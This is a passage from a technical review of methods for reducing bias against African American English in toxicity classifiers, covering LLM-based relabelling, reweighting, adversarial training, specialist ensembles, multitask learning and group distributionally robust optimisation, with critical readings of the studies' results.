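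Dilution makes the result for relabelling more surprising. Relabelling reduced the false positive rate by only one point more than DataMaps-Hard did, but it reduced the gap by 1.64 points more. This is probably because the gap includes every flag. When a filter stops flagging the kind of tweets that annotators misread, the gap shrinks, but the false positive rate doesn't change because the annotators had labelled those tweets toxic. The author test can therefore detect a correction that the dialect test misses, but the gap also shrinks when a filter stops flagging abusive tweets by Black authors.

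A target gap of zero assumes that both groups of authors write abusive tweets equally often. If one group in the sample did so one percentage point more often, a perfect filter would have a gap of one point. This makes it uncertain how much of the 5.37-point gap is bias. A difference in how often the groups write abusive tweets can't explain the fall to 3.67 points, since the filters ran on the same tweets and only the training labels had changed.

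### How good are the new labels?

The main evidence that the relabelling was right is that Zhou and colleagues checked 50 of the 954 changed tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes. At that rate, about 150 of the 954 changes were mistakes. With a sample this small, sampling error alone could put the true agreement rate anywhere from about 71% to 92%, which would mean roughly 80 to 270 mistakes. The check also doesn't show how many tweets the procedure wrongly left labelled toxic.

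Some of the mistakes could have come from the translator. GPT-3 may have handled AAE poorly, and a model with that weakness can mistranslate an expression, leave it out or replace it with something polite. If it turned an insult into a mild remark, the classifier would correctly label the translation harmless, and the procedure would then wrongly give the original tweet the same label. Reclaimed slurs are especially difficult, because translating one as "friend" assumes that the tweet's author belongs to the group that reclaimed it. Zhou and colleagues presented the method as a proof of concept, warned against using it in the real world and recommended collecting labels from people who speak AAE instead.

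I would still take their comparison seriously, wrong labels and all.

 DataMaps-Hard barely moved the gap between authors, and that finding doesn't depend on GPT-3's translations at all.

### Newer translators

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full procedure of translating, judging again and retraining, but several studies have tested parts of it with much newer models.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,479 real AAE tweets into mainstream English and back. The resulting tweets were very close in meaning to the originals, averaging 0.95 on an automatic similarity measure. Three native speakers of AAE also checked 2,000 of the examples. In 91.3% of cases, all three gave the same answer about whether the meaning had survived. This figure measures agreement among the annotators, not the share of translations they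 found faithful.

Translating back can also help separate bad translations from dialect bias. The researchers measured how often a model gave a tweet and its mainstream version the same sentiment label, first over all tweets and then over only those that kept their label after the round trip and whose back-translation the native speakers found natural. For Gemma 3, one of Google's open models, agreement was 84.9% over all tweets and 86.6% over the restricted set, a difference within the margin of error. Bad translation therefore seems to explain little of that model's inconsistency.

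A developer could add the same check to relabelling and change a label only if the classifier marks the original as toxic, the mainstream version as harmless and the back-translation as toxic. If the translator had removed an insult, the back-translation would often be marked harmless, and the tweet would keep its original label. The check would work less well with a strongly biased classifier, which might mark the softened tweet as toxic just because it was in AAE again.

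*Not Safe for All* relies on the same assumption as Zhou and colleagues, that translating a text between dialects preserves its label, but it translates in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4 translated 4,616 labelled image prompts into five dialects, and each translation kept the label of its original. Gemini 2.5 Pro then translated everything back, and the results differed negligibly from the originals on two toxicity scorers and a measure of meaning. This is encouraging, although image prompts contain far less banter and fewer reclaimed slurs than tweets.

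In the same study, OpenAI's moderation filter caught 30.0% of the toxic prompts in mainstream English but 3.1 percentage points fewer in AAE. Changing labels only from toxic to harmless can't fix this error, because the filter already misses toxic text in AAE. Relabelling would also have to find AAE texts labelled harmless whose mainstream version is toxic.

It is still partly unclear whether newer models know AAE well enough. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans rated AAE continuations by three language models at least as highly as human ones for coherence and for sounding like something a Black American might say. But they tended to disagree that the original tweets contained AAE features, giving them an average rating of −0.57, compared with 0.99 for GPT's versions. The models may have been writing a more conspicuous AAE than people use on Twitter, and writing recognisable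 AAE is a different skill from understanding a tweet.

Human translations would avoid the problem, but few exist. Besides the 2,019 pairs that Kondapally and colleagues used, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* lists a set of 346 AAE texts with counterparts written by AAE speakers. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used human-written pairs alongside machine-translated ones to audit reward models, not to correct labels. Sets of this size are large enough to test a translator, but relabelling requires a translation of each doubtful tweet in the training data.

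### Why not ask a newer model directly?

A simpler procedure would skip the translation and have a language model label the original tweets. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, tested this on seven datasets. They collected labels from models including GPT-4 and Llama 3, trained classifiers on those labels, and ran them on tweets in both dialects. The classifiers put AAE tweets into categories such as hate and abuse more often than mainstream tweets, and had a higher false positive rate on AAE. Mentioning the dialect in the labelling prompt made the models assign AAE tweets to these categories even more often, whereas mentioning it to Sap and colleagues' human annotators had the opposite effect.

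More recent models have the same weakness. Nearly all the models in Törnberg's experiment, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, showed it. This is a reason to keep the translation step, since a classifier that receives only the mainstream version has no dialect to react to. Showing it both versions could be a mistake, because Kondapally and colleagues found that stereotyping of AAE writers was worse in side-by-side comparisons and increased again when the prompt named the dialects. They measured character traits, so the effect on toxicity labels could differ.

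Törnberg also warns that comparing a model's labels with human ones on a small sample is unlikely to expose this kind of bias. A better test of relabelling would start from labels whose errors are known. *Fair-OBNC* (2024) does this for fraud detection. It deliberately corrupts labels in a dataset, applies several correction methods, and measures how well each restores the original labels. The paper's own method, which takes group membership into account, restored labels best among the correction methods and came closest to equal rates of positive labels across groups. Using equal rates as the measure of fairness assumes, as the author test does, that the true rates are equal.

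For dialect, the errors would have to be realistic, because annotators don't misread AAE at random. One could take tweets that ordinary annotators had labelled, have AAE speakers label them independently, and count how many disagreements the translation method resolves in the speakers' favour. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* shows that such labels can be collected on a small scale. It collected emotion labels for 875 tweets, using only African American annotators fluent in AAE for the tweets with the most AAE features. Measured against those labels, SpanEmo, a popular emotion model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of AAE tweets and 25% of mainstream ones. A toxicity set of the same size would be too small to train a filter, but it would test relabelling far better than 50 tweets did.

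## Reweighting, adversarial training and specialist models for tweet classifiers

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because its published gains looked small, and they left a reweighting method to future work. Both of these earlier methods keep the annotators' labels and change how a filter learns from them. Two later methods also keep the labels, but they make the filter use dialect rather than ignore it.

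### Giving more weight to the exceptions

A filter learns that a phrase signals abuse when nearly every training tweet that contains it has a toxic label. Mozafari, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2020), in *Hate Speech Detection and Racial Bias Mitigation in Social Media*, tried to weaken these associations by giving the exceptions more weight in training. They adapted a method that other researchers had built for fact-checking models. The method needs no dialect labels, and it bases weights on phrases rather than group size.

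For each two-word phrase j and label c, the method computes

b(j, c) = [Σ (1 + α_i) over tweets with phrase j and label c] / [Σ (1 + α_i) over all tweets with phrase j]

Here α_i is an extra weight for tweet i, which can't be negative. If every α is zero, b is simply the share of the phrase's tweets that have label c. The method then looks for the weights that minimise

Σ_j max_c b(j, c) + λ·‖α‖

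where ‖α‖ is the overall size of the extra weights and λ controls how strongly the method discourages large ones. During training, the filter's loss on tweet i counts 1 + α_i times.

Suppose a phrase occurs in ten tweets, eight labelled offensive and two harmless, so that b is 0.8 for "offensive". If each harmless tweet counts four times, b falls to 8/(8 + 8), or 0.5, and the phrase no longer predicts the label. In practice, the λ term would stop the weights from growing that far. But if annotators labelled all ten tweets offensive, b is 1 whatever the weights are. Reweighting therefore can't help where annotators misread a dialect expression every time.

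Mozafari and colleagues trained BERT, a Google language model, on two Twitter datasets. One had 19,697 tweets labelled as racism, sexism or neither. Davidson and colleagues published the other in 2017, and it was the smaller of the two datasets that Sap and colleagues had analysed. Mozafari and colleagues then ran each filter on 10,000 AAE-aligned and 10,000 white-aligned tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. The table gives the average probability that the filters assigned to each label.

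| Label | AAE-aligned tweets, before and after | White-aligned tweets, before and after | Ratio, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racism | 4.9%, 2.8% | 0.5%, 0.7% | 10.6, 3.7 |
| Sexism | 16.2%, about 24% | 5.5%, 9.2% | 2.9, 2.6 |
| Hate | 5.8%, 4.3% | 2.6%, 3.1% | 2.2, 1.4 |
| Offensive | 36.0%, 19.3% | 14.3%, 10.6% | 2.5, 1.8 |

For "offensive", the gap between the two sets of tweets shrank from 21.7 percentage points to 8.7, a large improvement. I don't think the lower ratio for "sexism" is a reduction in bias, though Mozafari and colleagues count it as one. The 24% figure, which follows from the white-aligned rate and the ratio, means the reweighted filter was more likely than the original to call AAE tweets sexist. The gap grew from about 11 points to about 14, and the ratio fell only because the white-aligned rate rose by a larger proportion.

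The reweighted filters also did worse on their own test sets. F1 fell from 81 to 78 on the racism and sexism data and from 91 to 86 on the Davidson data. Some loss was expected because the same phrases predict the labels in the test sets, including any that annotators got wrong. The study doesn't report false positive rates by dialect, so it doesn't show how many of the removed flags were mistakes.

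Mozafari and colleagues conclude that substantial bias remains, and they suspect that part of it comes from BERT's pretraining. Most of the racist tweets in the training data were anti-Muslim, yet the filter was ten times as likely to label AAE-aligned tweets racist, and most of those it labeled racist contained racial slurs. Reweighting the training tweets would not remove an association that BERT already had.

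### Training the filter to hide dialect

Adversarial training is meant to remove dialect information from the classifier's input. In *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Xia and colleagues built a filter from an encoder, which turns a tweet into a list of numbers, and a classifier, which predicts toxicity from those numbers. They added a second network, the adversary, trained to predict the tweet's inferred dialect from the same numbers. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the classifier presumably can't use dialect either.

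Training has two phases:

1. The encoder and the classifier learn to predict toxicity in the ordinary way, and the developer keeps the best version.
2. The adversary trains for two passes through the data while the encoder stays fixed. Then the encoder and the classifier train for two passes while the adversary stays fixed. This alternation repeats for ten rounds.

In the second phase, the encoder and the classifier minimise

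α·L(classifier's prediction, toxicity label) + (1 − α)·L(adversary's prediction, 0.5)

L is the usual training loss, and the second L term is smallest when the adversary gives every tweet a 50% chance of being in AAE. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on defeating the adversary. A large α caused overfitting, and an α near zero made the filter bad at detecting abuse.

They trained one filter on the Davidson data and one on the larger dataset from Founta and colleagues. They tested each on the AAE tweets in its own test set and on the 20,000 tweets associated with African American users that they assumed to be harmless. These are the false positive rates for offensive or abusive language:

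| Training data | Test tweets | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | AAE tweets in the test set | 20.94% | 17.69% |
| Founta | 20,000 assumed harmless | 16.44% | 14.29% |
| Davidson | AAE tweets in the test set | 38.27% | 42.59% |
| Davidson | 20,000 assumed harmless | 23.68% | 24.34% |

The overall cost was slight. Accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each dataset, and F1 rose by somewhat less than one.

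Xia and colleagues say that their method can "substantially reduce" false positives on AAE, whereas Zhou and colleagues saw "only small improvements in fairness". The results fit Zhou and colleagues' description better. Adversarial training removed 13% to 16% of the false positives with the Founta data and added some with the Davidson data. There are no false positive rates for white-aligned tweets, so the gains on the Founta data could come from the filter becoming more lenient towards all tweets.

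Xia and colleagues attribute the failure on the Davidson data to the test set. Annotators had labelled 97% of its AAE tweets toxic, which left only 49 that could be false positives, too few for a four-point rise to mean much. That is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why the rate failed to fall on the other 20,000 tweets. The training data is a more likely cause. If nearly all of its AAE tweets are labelled toxic, an encoder that hides dialect also loses much of the information that predicts the labels, so the goals of hiding dialect and predicting toxicity conflict.

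The encoder didn't remove dialect information very well either. The adversary's accuracy fell by no more than about ten points on either dataset, and trying to lower it further made the filter's accuracy collapse. Using several adversaries at once usually removed more of the dialect information but didn't reliably lower the false positive rate.

### The same methods on RoBERTa

Xia and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. In *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models*, Iftimie and Zinn (2020) repeated the method with RoBERTa, a much larger pretrained language model. They wrote the paper in December 2020 but did not post it until 2025, so it does not cover recent models.

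They also tried gradient negation, a simpler version of the same idea. The classifier and the adversary train at the same time, and each produces a gradient that would change the encoder to make its own task easier. Training applies the classifier's gradient unchanged but multiplies the adversary's by −λ, which pushes the encoder to make dialect harder to recover.

Iftimie and Zinn measured bias by adding up three gaps between AAE and white-aligned tweets: the gap in the share the filter labelled abusive, the gap in the share of abusive tweets it labelled correctly, and the gap in the share of normal tweets it labelled correctly. They used the Founta data and dropped white-aligned tweets from the training set until the dialects were equally common. With the usual mix of labels in each dialect, debiasing barely changed the total, which was 0.305 before debiasing, 0.288 with gradient negation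 and 0.312 with the method of Xia and colleagues.

They then dropped more white-aligned tweets so that each dialect had the same proportions of normal, spam, abusive and hateful tweets. Balancing alone left the total at 0.307, but adding either debiasing method lowered it to about 0.25. This fits the failure on the Davidson data, because an encoder can hide dialect with less loss of accuracy when dialect no longer helps to predict the label.

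The gap between the dialects narrowed partly because the filter made more mistakes on white-aligned tweets. The share of these wrongly labeled hateful rose from 2.3% to 3.0% with gradient negation and to 5.8% with the other method. The share of AAE tweets wrongly labeled abusive fell from 10.7% to 8.6%, but the share wrongly labeled hateful rose from 1.5% to at least 3.4%. Accuracy had already dropped from 80.1% to 77.7% when Iftimie and Zinn balanced the data, and debiasing lowered it further, to 77.0% or 74.9% depending on the method.

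The gain disappeared when the four labels were merged into toxic and harmless, a split closer to the decision a platform has to make. The total was 0.206 without debiasing and 0.202 or 0.223 with it.

In the study's runs with the usual mix of labels, accuracy at predicting dialect fell from 83% to below 27%, but this drop doesn't by itself show that the encoder hid dialect. About 83% of the test tweets were white-aligned, so a model could have reached the starting accuracy by always answering "white-aligned". A better check would be to train a new dialect classifier on the finished encoder and see how much dialect information it recovers.

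### A specialist classifier for AAE

If hiding dialect works badly, a developer can instead train a separate classifier for African American English (AAE). Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework*, combined three models. A general BERT classifier labels every tweet and passes the harmless ones. If it flags a tweet, the dialect model of Blodgett and colleagues estimates the probability that the tweet is in AAE. If that probability is at least 0.6, the specialist AAE classifier makes the final decision.

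The specialist is also a BERT model. Halevy and colleagues first trained it to predict missing words in tweets by African American authors, so that it would learn the dialect, and then trained it on the AAE tweets in the toxicity datasets.

This design can only remove flags from AAE tweets. The ensemble's false positive rate on AAE therefore cannot be higher than that of its general classifier, and it must miss at least as much abuse. Tests need to measure how many false positives it removes relative to the additional abuse it misses.

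The researchers used the Davidson data, the Founta data and two larger collections that they merged from several Twitter datasets. The filter had to find toxic tweets of any kind in one merged collection and only hateful tweets in the other. They trained each model ten times and averaged the results.

| Dataset | False positive rate on AAE, BERT | False positive rate on AAE, ensemble | Toxic AAE tweets missed, BERT | Toxic AAE tweets missed, ensemble |
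|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 30.8% | 26.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Founta | 22.9% | 18.3% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Merged, toxic | 30.0% | 27.7% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Merged, hate only | 3.5% | 0.8% | 52.4% | 79.5% |

The false positive rate fell on all four datasets, and F1 never dropped by more than 0.006. However, only about 13 AAE tweets in the Davidson test set and 17 in the Founta test set were labeled harmless. With so few tweets, a fall of 4.6 points means that the ensemble reduced the number of wrongly flagged tweets by less than one per run, on average.

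In the merged hate data, which had far more AAE tweets without a hate label, the ensemble missed four in five of the AAE tweets labelled as hate. If the test set held a tenth of the AAE tweets, as the researchers' random split implies, the ensemble wrongly flagged about 15 fewer harmless tweets but missed about 13 more hateful ones. F1 fell only slightly, from 0.522 to 0.516, because AAE tweets made up about 5% of the data.

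Halevy and colleagues argue that some of the extra misses are the annotators' mistakes rather than the ensemble's, since annotators tend to overstate the toxicity of AAE. They read the 17 AAE tweets for which the ensemble's output differed from the annotators' labels in one run. Annotators had labeled ten of these toxic, and the researchers judged that five of the ten were not. This supports their argument, but the sample is tiny and they were judging their own system.

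They also compared how often the filters flagged each dialect, a measure that doesn't depend on the labels. On the merged toxic data, BERT flagged AAE tweets 2.85 times as often as mainstream ones, and the ensemble barely reduced that ratio, to 2.78. On the hate data, the ensemble overcorrected, lowering the ratio from 1.23 to 0.45.

Two other tested methods did no better. One penalises the filter for relying on chosen phrases. A version of this method lowered the false positive rate on AAE from 22.9% to 20.6% on the Founta data but raised it from 30.0% to 39.2% on the merged toxic data. The other, MinDiff, penalises differences between the filter's scores for AAE and for other text. On the merged toxic data, the filter trained with MinDiff had an average F1 of 0.227, against 0.890 for ordinary BERT, and its F1 varied widely from run to run.

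### Depending on a dialect detector in use

Adversarial training needs dialect labels only while the filter is being trained, whereas the ensemble needs a dialect label for every tweet the general classifier flags, for as long as the filter is in use. A wrong label can change the outcome for that tweet.

Halevy and colleagues judged that three of the ten toxic tweets the ensemble missed were not in AAE. Two of the three were attacks on Black people. The general classifier had correctly flagged both, but the dialect model misclassified them as AAE and the specialist classified them as non-toxic. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the specialist's training data had too few examples of that kind of abuse. These errors are particularly bad in a system meant to treat Black users more fairly.

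A stricter probability threshold of 0.8 would have avoided these errors, because the dialect model would not have classed any of the three tweets as AAE. But it also leaves very few tweets for the specialist. In the Founta test set, the number of AAE tweets drops from 117 to 7.

Someone who learned that AAE-like spelling gets a tweet a second, more lenient review could also imitate it to get insults past the filter. The third misrouted tweet was full of abbreviations such as "shd b gvn", a kind of spelling that people also use to avoid moderation.

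### Teaching the filter to recognise dialect

Multitask learning lets a filter use dialect information without needing a dialect detector when it runs. Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024), in *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, trained one encoder for several tasks, including predicting whether a text is in AAE. Each task has its own small classifier, or head, on top of the encoder. Training alternates between the tasks, and each task adjusts its own head and the shared encoder. The developer can discard the dialect head after training.

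This is the reverse of adversarial training, which rewards the encoder for discarding information about dialect. An encoder that recognises AAE may be able to interpret words in context. For example, the suffix "-ass" in "We was at some random-ass bar" is ordinary AAE, not a lewd remark.

The researchers used about 45,000 posts from online communities. Annotators had labelled each post for offensiveness, intent to offend, lewdness, whether it targeted a social group, and whether its author belonged to that group. To get dialect labels, the researchers trained their own detector on Blodgett and colleagues' tweets. It found 74% of the AAE tweets in a balanced test, compared with 64% for the original dialect model, though the test labels were also inferred.

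They compared filters that learned only offensiveness with filters that learned all five judgements, each with and without the dialect head. These are averages over five runs:

| Filter | False positive rate, AAE | False positive rate, other posts | Offensive AAE posts caught | F1, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% | 91.8% | 0.875 |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% | 93.8% | 0.875 |
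| Five judgements | 33.1% | 18.1% | 93.4% | 0.882 |
| Five judgements and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% | 93.5% | 0.879 |

Adding dialect to the simplest filter lowered the false positive rate on AAE and raised the share of offensive AAE posts it caught. Both changes were statistically significant. A filter that had only become more lenient would have caught fewer offensive posts, so this looks like a small but real improvement in how the filter handled AAE. Overall F1 didn't change.

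The best filter, however, learned the five judgements together without a dialect head. This reduced the AAE false positive rate to 33.1%, and adding a dialect head raised it to 35.3%. Spliethöver and colleagues present dialect modelling as a route to fairness, but their results for offensiveness better support giving the filter more detailed labels.

One of those labels, whether the author belongs to the targeted group, seems especially useful for reclaimed slurs. A filter trained on this label alone never identified such an author, so its F1 was zero. Adding a dialect head raised F1 to 0.108, and training on all five judgements raised it to 0.235. That is still poor, but the filter had only the text as input.

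Dialect modelling had mixed effects on lewdness detection. In the single-task filter, it lowered F1 slightly on AAE posts, from 0.842 to 0.836, but raised it on other posts. In the five-task filter, these effects were reversed.

### Hiding dialect or modelling it

Hiding dialect from a filter does no harm if AAE and toxicity merely occur together in the data, but it can cause errors when dialect changes what words mean. If an expression is an insult in mainstream English and harmless in AAE, a filter that can't tell the dialects apart has to give it the same score in both. Hiding dialect also requires an encoder that can separate it from abuse. Accuracy collapsed when Xia and colleagues tried to hide dialect more thoroughly, which suggests that the encoder often can't.

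A filter that models dialect can treat a word differently in AAE, but it still has to learn the difference from the annotators' labels. In the Davidson data, 98% of the tweets that Halevy and colleagues classed as AAE had a toxic label, so a specialist model trained on them has hardly any harmless examples to learn from. Multitask training also does nothing to stop a filter from using what it learns about dialect to flag AAE more often.

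The evidence for modelling dialect is a little better than the evidence for adversarial training. Spliethöver and colleagues reduced both false positives and false negatives on AAE, while adversarial training helped on one of two datasets and did almost nothing for RoBERTa until Iftimie and Zinn rebalanced the data. But Spliethöver and colleagues' dialect head removed only 5% of the false positives on AAE, and the best filter in their study still wrongly flagged a third of harmless AAE posts, compared with 18% of other harmless posts. Those figures depend on the original annotators' labels, which they had to assume were unbiased. None of these studies had a test set labelled by AAE speakers, which could change the ranking.

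## Group distributionally robust optimisation on toxic comments

Ordinary training puts little weight on a small group's errors. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) instead minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. Like reweighting and adversarial training, it does not change the annotators' labels.

### Minimising the worst group's loss

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the model θ that minimises

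max over groups g of (average loss of θ on group g)

Each group combines an attribute, such as dialect, with a label. The training data for a toxicity filter might have four groups: harmless AAE, toxic AAE, harmless mainstream and toxic mainstream tweets. A filter that treats AAE as a sign of abuse has a high loss on the harmless AAE tweets. If that loss is the highest of the four, training can improve the objective only by lowering it. The developer needs group labels during training, but the finished filter runs without them.

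In practice, training keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss L_g of each group on the current examples.
2. Multiply q_g by exp(η·L_g), where η is a small step size.
3. Divide the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model, counting each example in proportion to its group's weight.

Suppose two groups each start with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.2 and 1.0, and η is 0.1. The weights become 0.5 × exp(0.02) = 0.510 and 0.5 × exp(0.1) = 0.553, and dividing by their sum gives 0.48 and 0.52. These changes compound, so if the losses stayed the same for 50 steps, the second group would hold 98% of the weight. Normally its loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights settle once the losses are equal. An earlier algorithm switched entirely to the worst group at each step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some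 settings.

A simpler alternative is to fix the weights in advance by group size. With N examples in total, G groups and n_g examples in group g, each example in g counts

N / (G × n_g)

times. If one group has 990 texts and the other has 10, each text in the large group counts about 0.5 times and each text in the small group counts 50 times, so both groups contribute equally. These weights take no account of how well the model is doing. A small group that the model handles easily gets as much weight as one that it keeps getting wrong.

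Sagawa and colleagues prove that for simple models with a convex loss (one where training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one), some set of fixed group weights leads to the same model as worst-group training. For neural networks, such weights may not exist. Even where they do, finding them requires solving the worst-group problem first.

### Why large networks need regularisation

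A large network can memorise its training data. Once it gets every training example right, the loss is close to zero for all groups, so the weight each group gets in training makes almost no difference. The errors on the small group appear only on new texts.

Sagawa and colleagues saw this on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Words like "never" are common in the contradictions, so models learn them as a shortcut. When the researchers trained BERT until it fitted the data, its worst-group accuracy on the training set was at least 99% with both ordinary training and Group DRO. On the test set, it was 65.7% with ordinary training and 66.4% with Group DRO.

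The remedy is regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data perfectly. A developer can, for example, stop training early or penalise large parameter values. The model then makes some errors on the training data, and the training objective determines which group they affect. With early stopping, worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI was 77.7% for Group DRO and 66.0% for ordinary training. Average accuracy was 81.4% for Group DRO and 82.8% for ordinary training. Fixed weights based on group size gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, lower than ordinary training.

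Small groups are also easier to memorise than large ones. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where C is a constant that the developer tunes and n_g is the number of training examples in the group. On a dataset of bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

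Regularisation doesn't correct wrong labels, and Group DRO can make their effect worse. If annotators mark a harmless AAE tweet as toxic, it goes into the toxic AAE group. A filter that correctly gives the tweet a low toxicity score then has a high loss on it. Enough such tweets can make this the group with the highest loss, and Group DRO will raise its weight until the filter learns to repeat the annotators' mistake.

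### Training without group labels

In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) developed an earlier version of the idea that needs no group labels, and tried it on AAE. They were worried about a feedback loop in which people whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next version has less of their data to learn from and serves them even worse.

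Their method requires only a guess at the smallest group's share of the data. It then minimises the worst average loss that any group of at least that size could have. For a suitable cut-off c, this amounts to minimising the average of

max(0, loss − c)²

over all examples. Examples with a loss below c drop out, and the square gives the largest losses extra influence. If a model does badly on AAE, AAE texts will make up much of what remains, even though nobody has labelled them.

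Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text completion, using 366,361 tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. They built ten simple systems that predict the next word from the previous one. Five used ordinary training and five used the robust method, with AAE making up between 10% and 90% of the training tweets. Each of 1,000 crowdworkers then retyped ten tweets, either all AAE or all mainstream, with help from one of the systems. The workers then rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it.

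The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user base would change over time. For AAE, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 with ordinary training to 4.0 with the robust method, and the share of users who would stay rose from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for mainstream English. The result is encouraging, but the workers were copying tweets, and many may not have spoken AAE themselves. Their comments suggest that they valued completions of slang more than those of common words, so part of the gain may reflect what people like in a keyboard.

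The method also can't distinguish a neglected dialect from bad data, since wrongly labelled or malicious examples have high losses too. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this and call their approach unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans and admissions.

### CivilComments and simple balancing

The usual benchmark for these methods in toxicity filtering is CivilComments, a set of online comments that Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) included in *WILDS*, their collection of tests for models that face unfamiliar data. Its groups are based on which of eight demographic categories a comment mentions (male, female, LGBT, Black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religions), not on its dialect. The benchmark has 269,038 training comments and 133,782 test comments, according to *Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023).

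In the training set, 16.4% of the comments that mention one of these identities are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the rest, so training on this data encourages a bias against identity words.

In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested whether Group DRO was better than just balancing the data. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the best settings.

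| Training method | Group labels used in training? | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 61.3% | 67.6% |
| Equal sampling of toxic and harmless (or of each MultiNLI label) | No | 67.5% | 68.0% |
| Equal sampling of all groups | Yes | 72.0% | 69.6% |
| Discarding examples until groups are equal | Yes | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 69.9% | 78.0% |

On CivilComments, the three methods that used group labels did about equally well, given the variation between runs. Balancing the labels alone produced more than half of the improvement. Discarding data worked as well as any other method and made training about seven times as fast as Group DRO. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where Sagawa and colleagues had also found that fixed weights failed.

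Group labels mattered most when choosing between trained models. When Idrissi and colleagues picked the model with the best average accuracy on the validation set (data held back for this choice), worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points for the three group-aware methods, averaged over four datasets. This is useful for work on dialect because a developer could have AAE speakers carefully label a small validation set, which would be far cheaper than labelling all the training data.

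### Calibration in a 2026 comparison

Worst-group accuracy depends only on which side of a cut-off each text's score falls. Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, also measured whether a given score meant the same thing for different groups. The study used 200,000 comments from the Civil Comments data, with 160,000 for training and 20,000 each for validation and testing. Surana trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, in three ways: ordinary training, reweighting by group size (weights capped at 50) and Group DRO.

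Each comment's group was the first identity it mentioned, combined with its label. Comments that mentioned no identity formed the background, which included 18,217 of the test comments.

Surana used two ranking measures. The first is the chance that a toxic background comment scores higher than a harmless comment that mentions the identity. It is low when a filter rates harmless remarks about a group above real abuse. The second is the chance that a toxic comment that mentions the identity scores higher than a harmless background comment, and it falls when a filter becomes too lenient towards comments about the group. These are the results for comments that mention white people:

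| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ranking measure | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| Second ranking measure | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error rate minus background error rate | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Calibration error minus background calibration error | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

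Both methods improved the first ranking measure for all eight identities that Surana reports, but lowered the second for every identity with enough toxic comments to measure it. AUC within each identity group stayed about the same, so the filters had not become better at separating toxic from harmless comments about a group. The methods had mainly made the filters rank comments about these groups lower relative to the background.

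At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the better ranking didn't reliably lead to fewer mistakes. For comments that mention Black people, reweighting widened the gap in error rates from 16.7 to 22.8 points, while Group DRO narrowed it to 14.7. Both methods narrowed the gap by two to four points for comments about Muslims and for comments about gay and lesbian people.

Reweighting and group DRO worsened calibration in different ways. The ordinary filter had a calibration error of only 0.010 on the background and a higher error for every identity group. Reweighting widened this gap for all eight groups. Group DRO shrank the gaps until none was statistically significant, but largely by raising the background error to 0.118. Compared with ordinary training, it raised the error for comments about white people from 0.087 to about 0.135, and lowered it only for comments about Jewish people.

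When the groups are defined partly by the label, balancing them should damage calibration somewhat, because it changes how common toxicity appears to be. Suppose 10 of every 100 comments of some kind are toxic. If each toxic comment counts nine times as much as a harmless one, toxic and harmless comments have equal total weight, and a filter with no other evidence learns to score all 100 at 0.5 instead of the correct 0.1. Group DRO did raise scores; the average for harmless comments about white people went from 0.214 to 0.253.

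Reweighting lowered that average to 0.129 but gave a few harmless comments extremely high scores. One of them, "Cops shoot white folks about half as often as black folks", went from 0.68 to 0.99. The 3.8% in the table is at most ten comments, but a platform that automatically removes anything above 0.99 would delete them. The ordinary filter scored no harmless comment that high in any of the three groups for which Surana gives this figure.

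### Repairs after training

Surana then tried three ways of repairing the finished filters. Temperature scaling divides a model's raw outputs by a number T before turning them into probabilities. A T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves scores away from it. The best value was 1.0 for all three filters, so temperature scaling left their scores unchanged.

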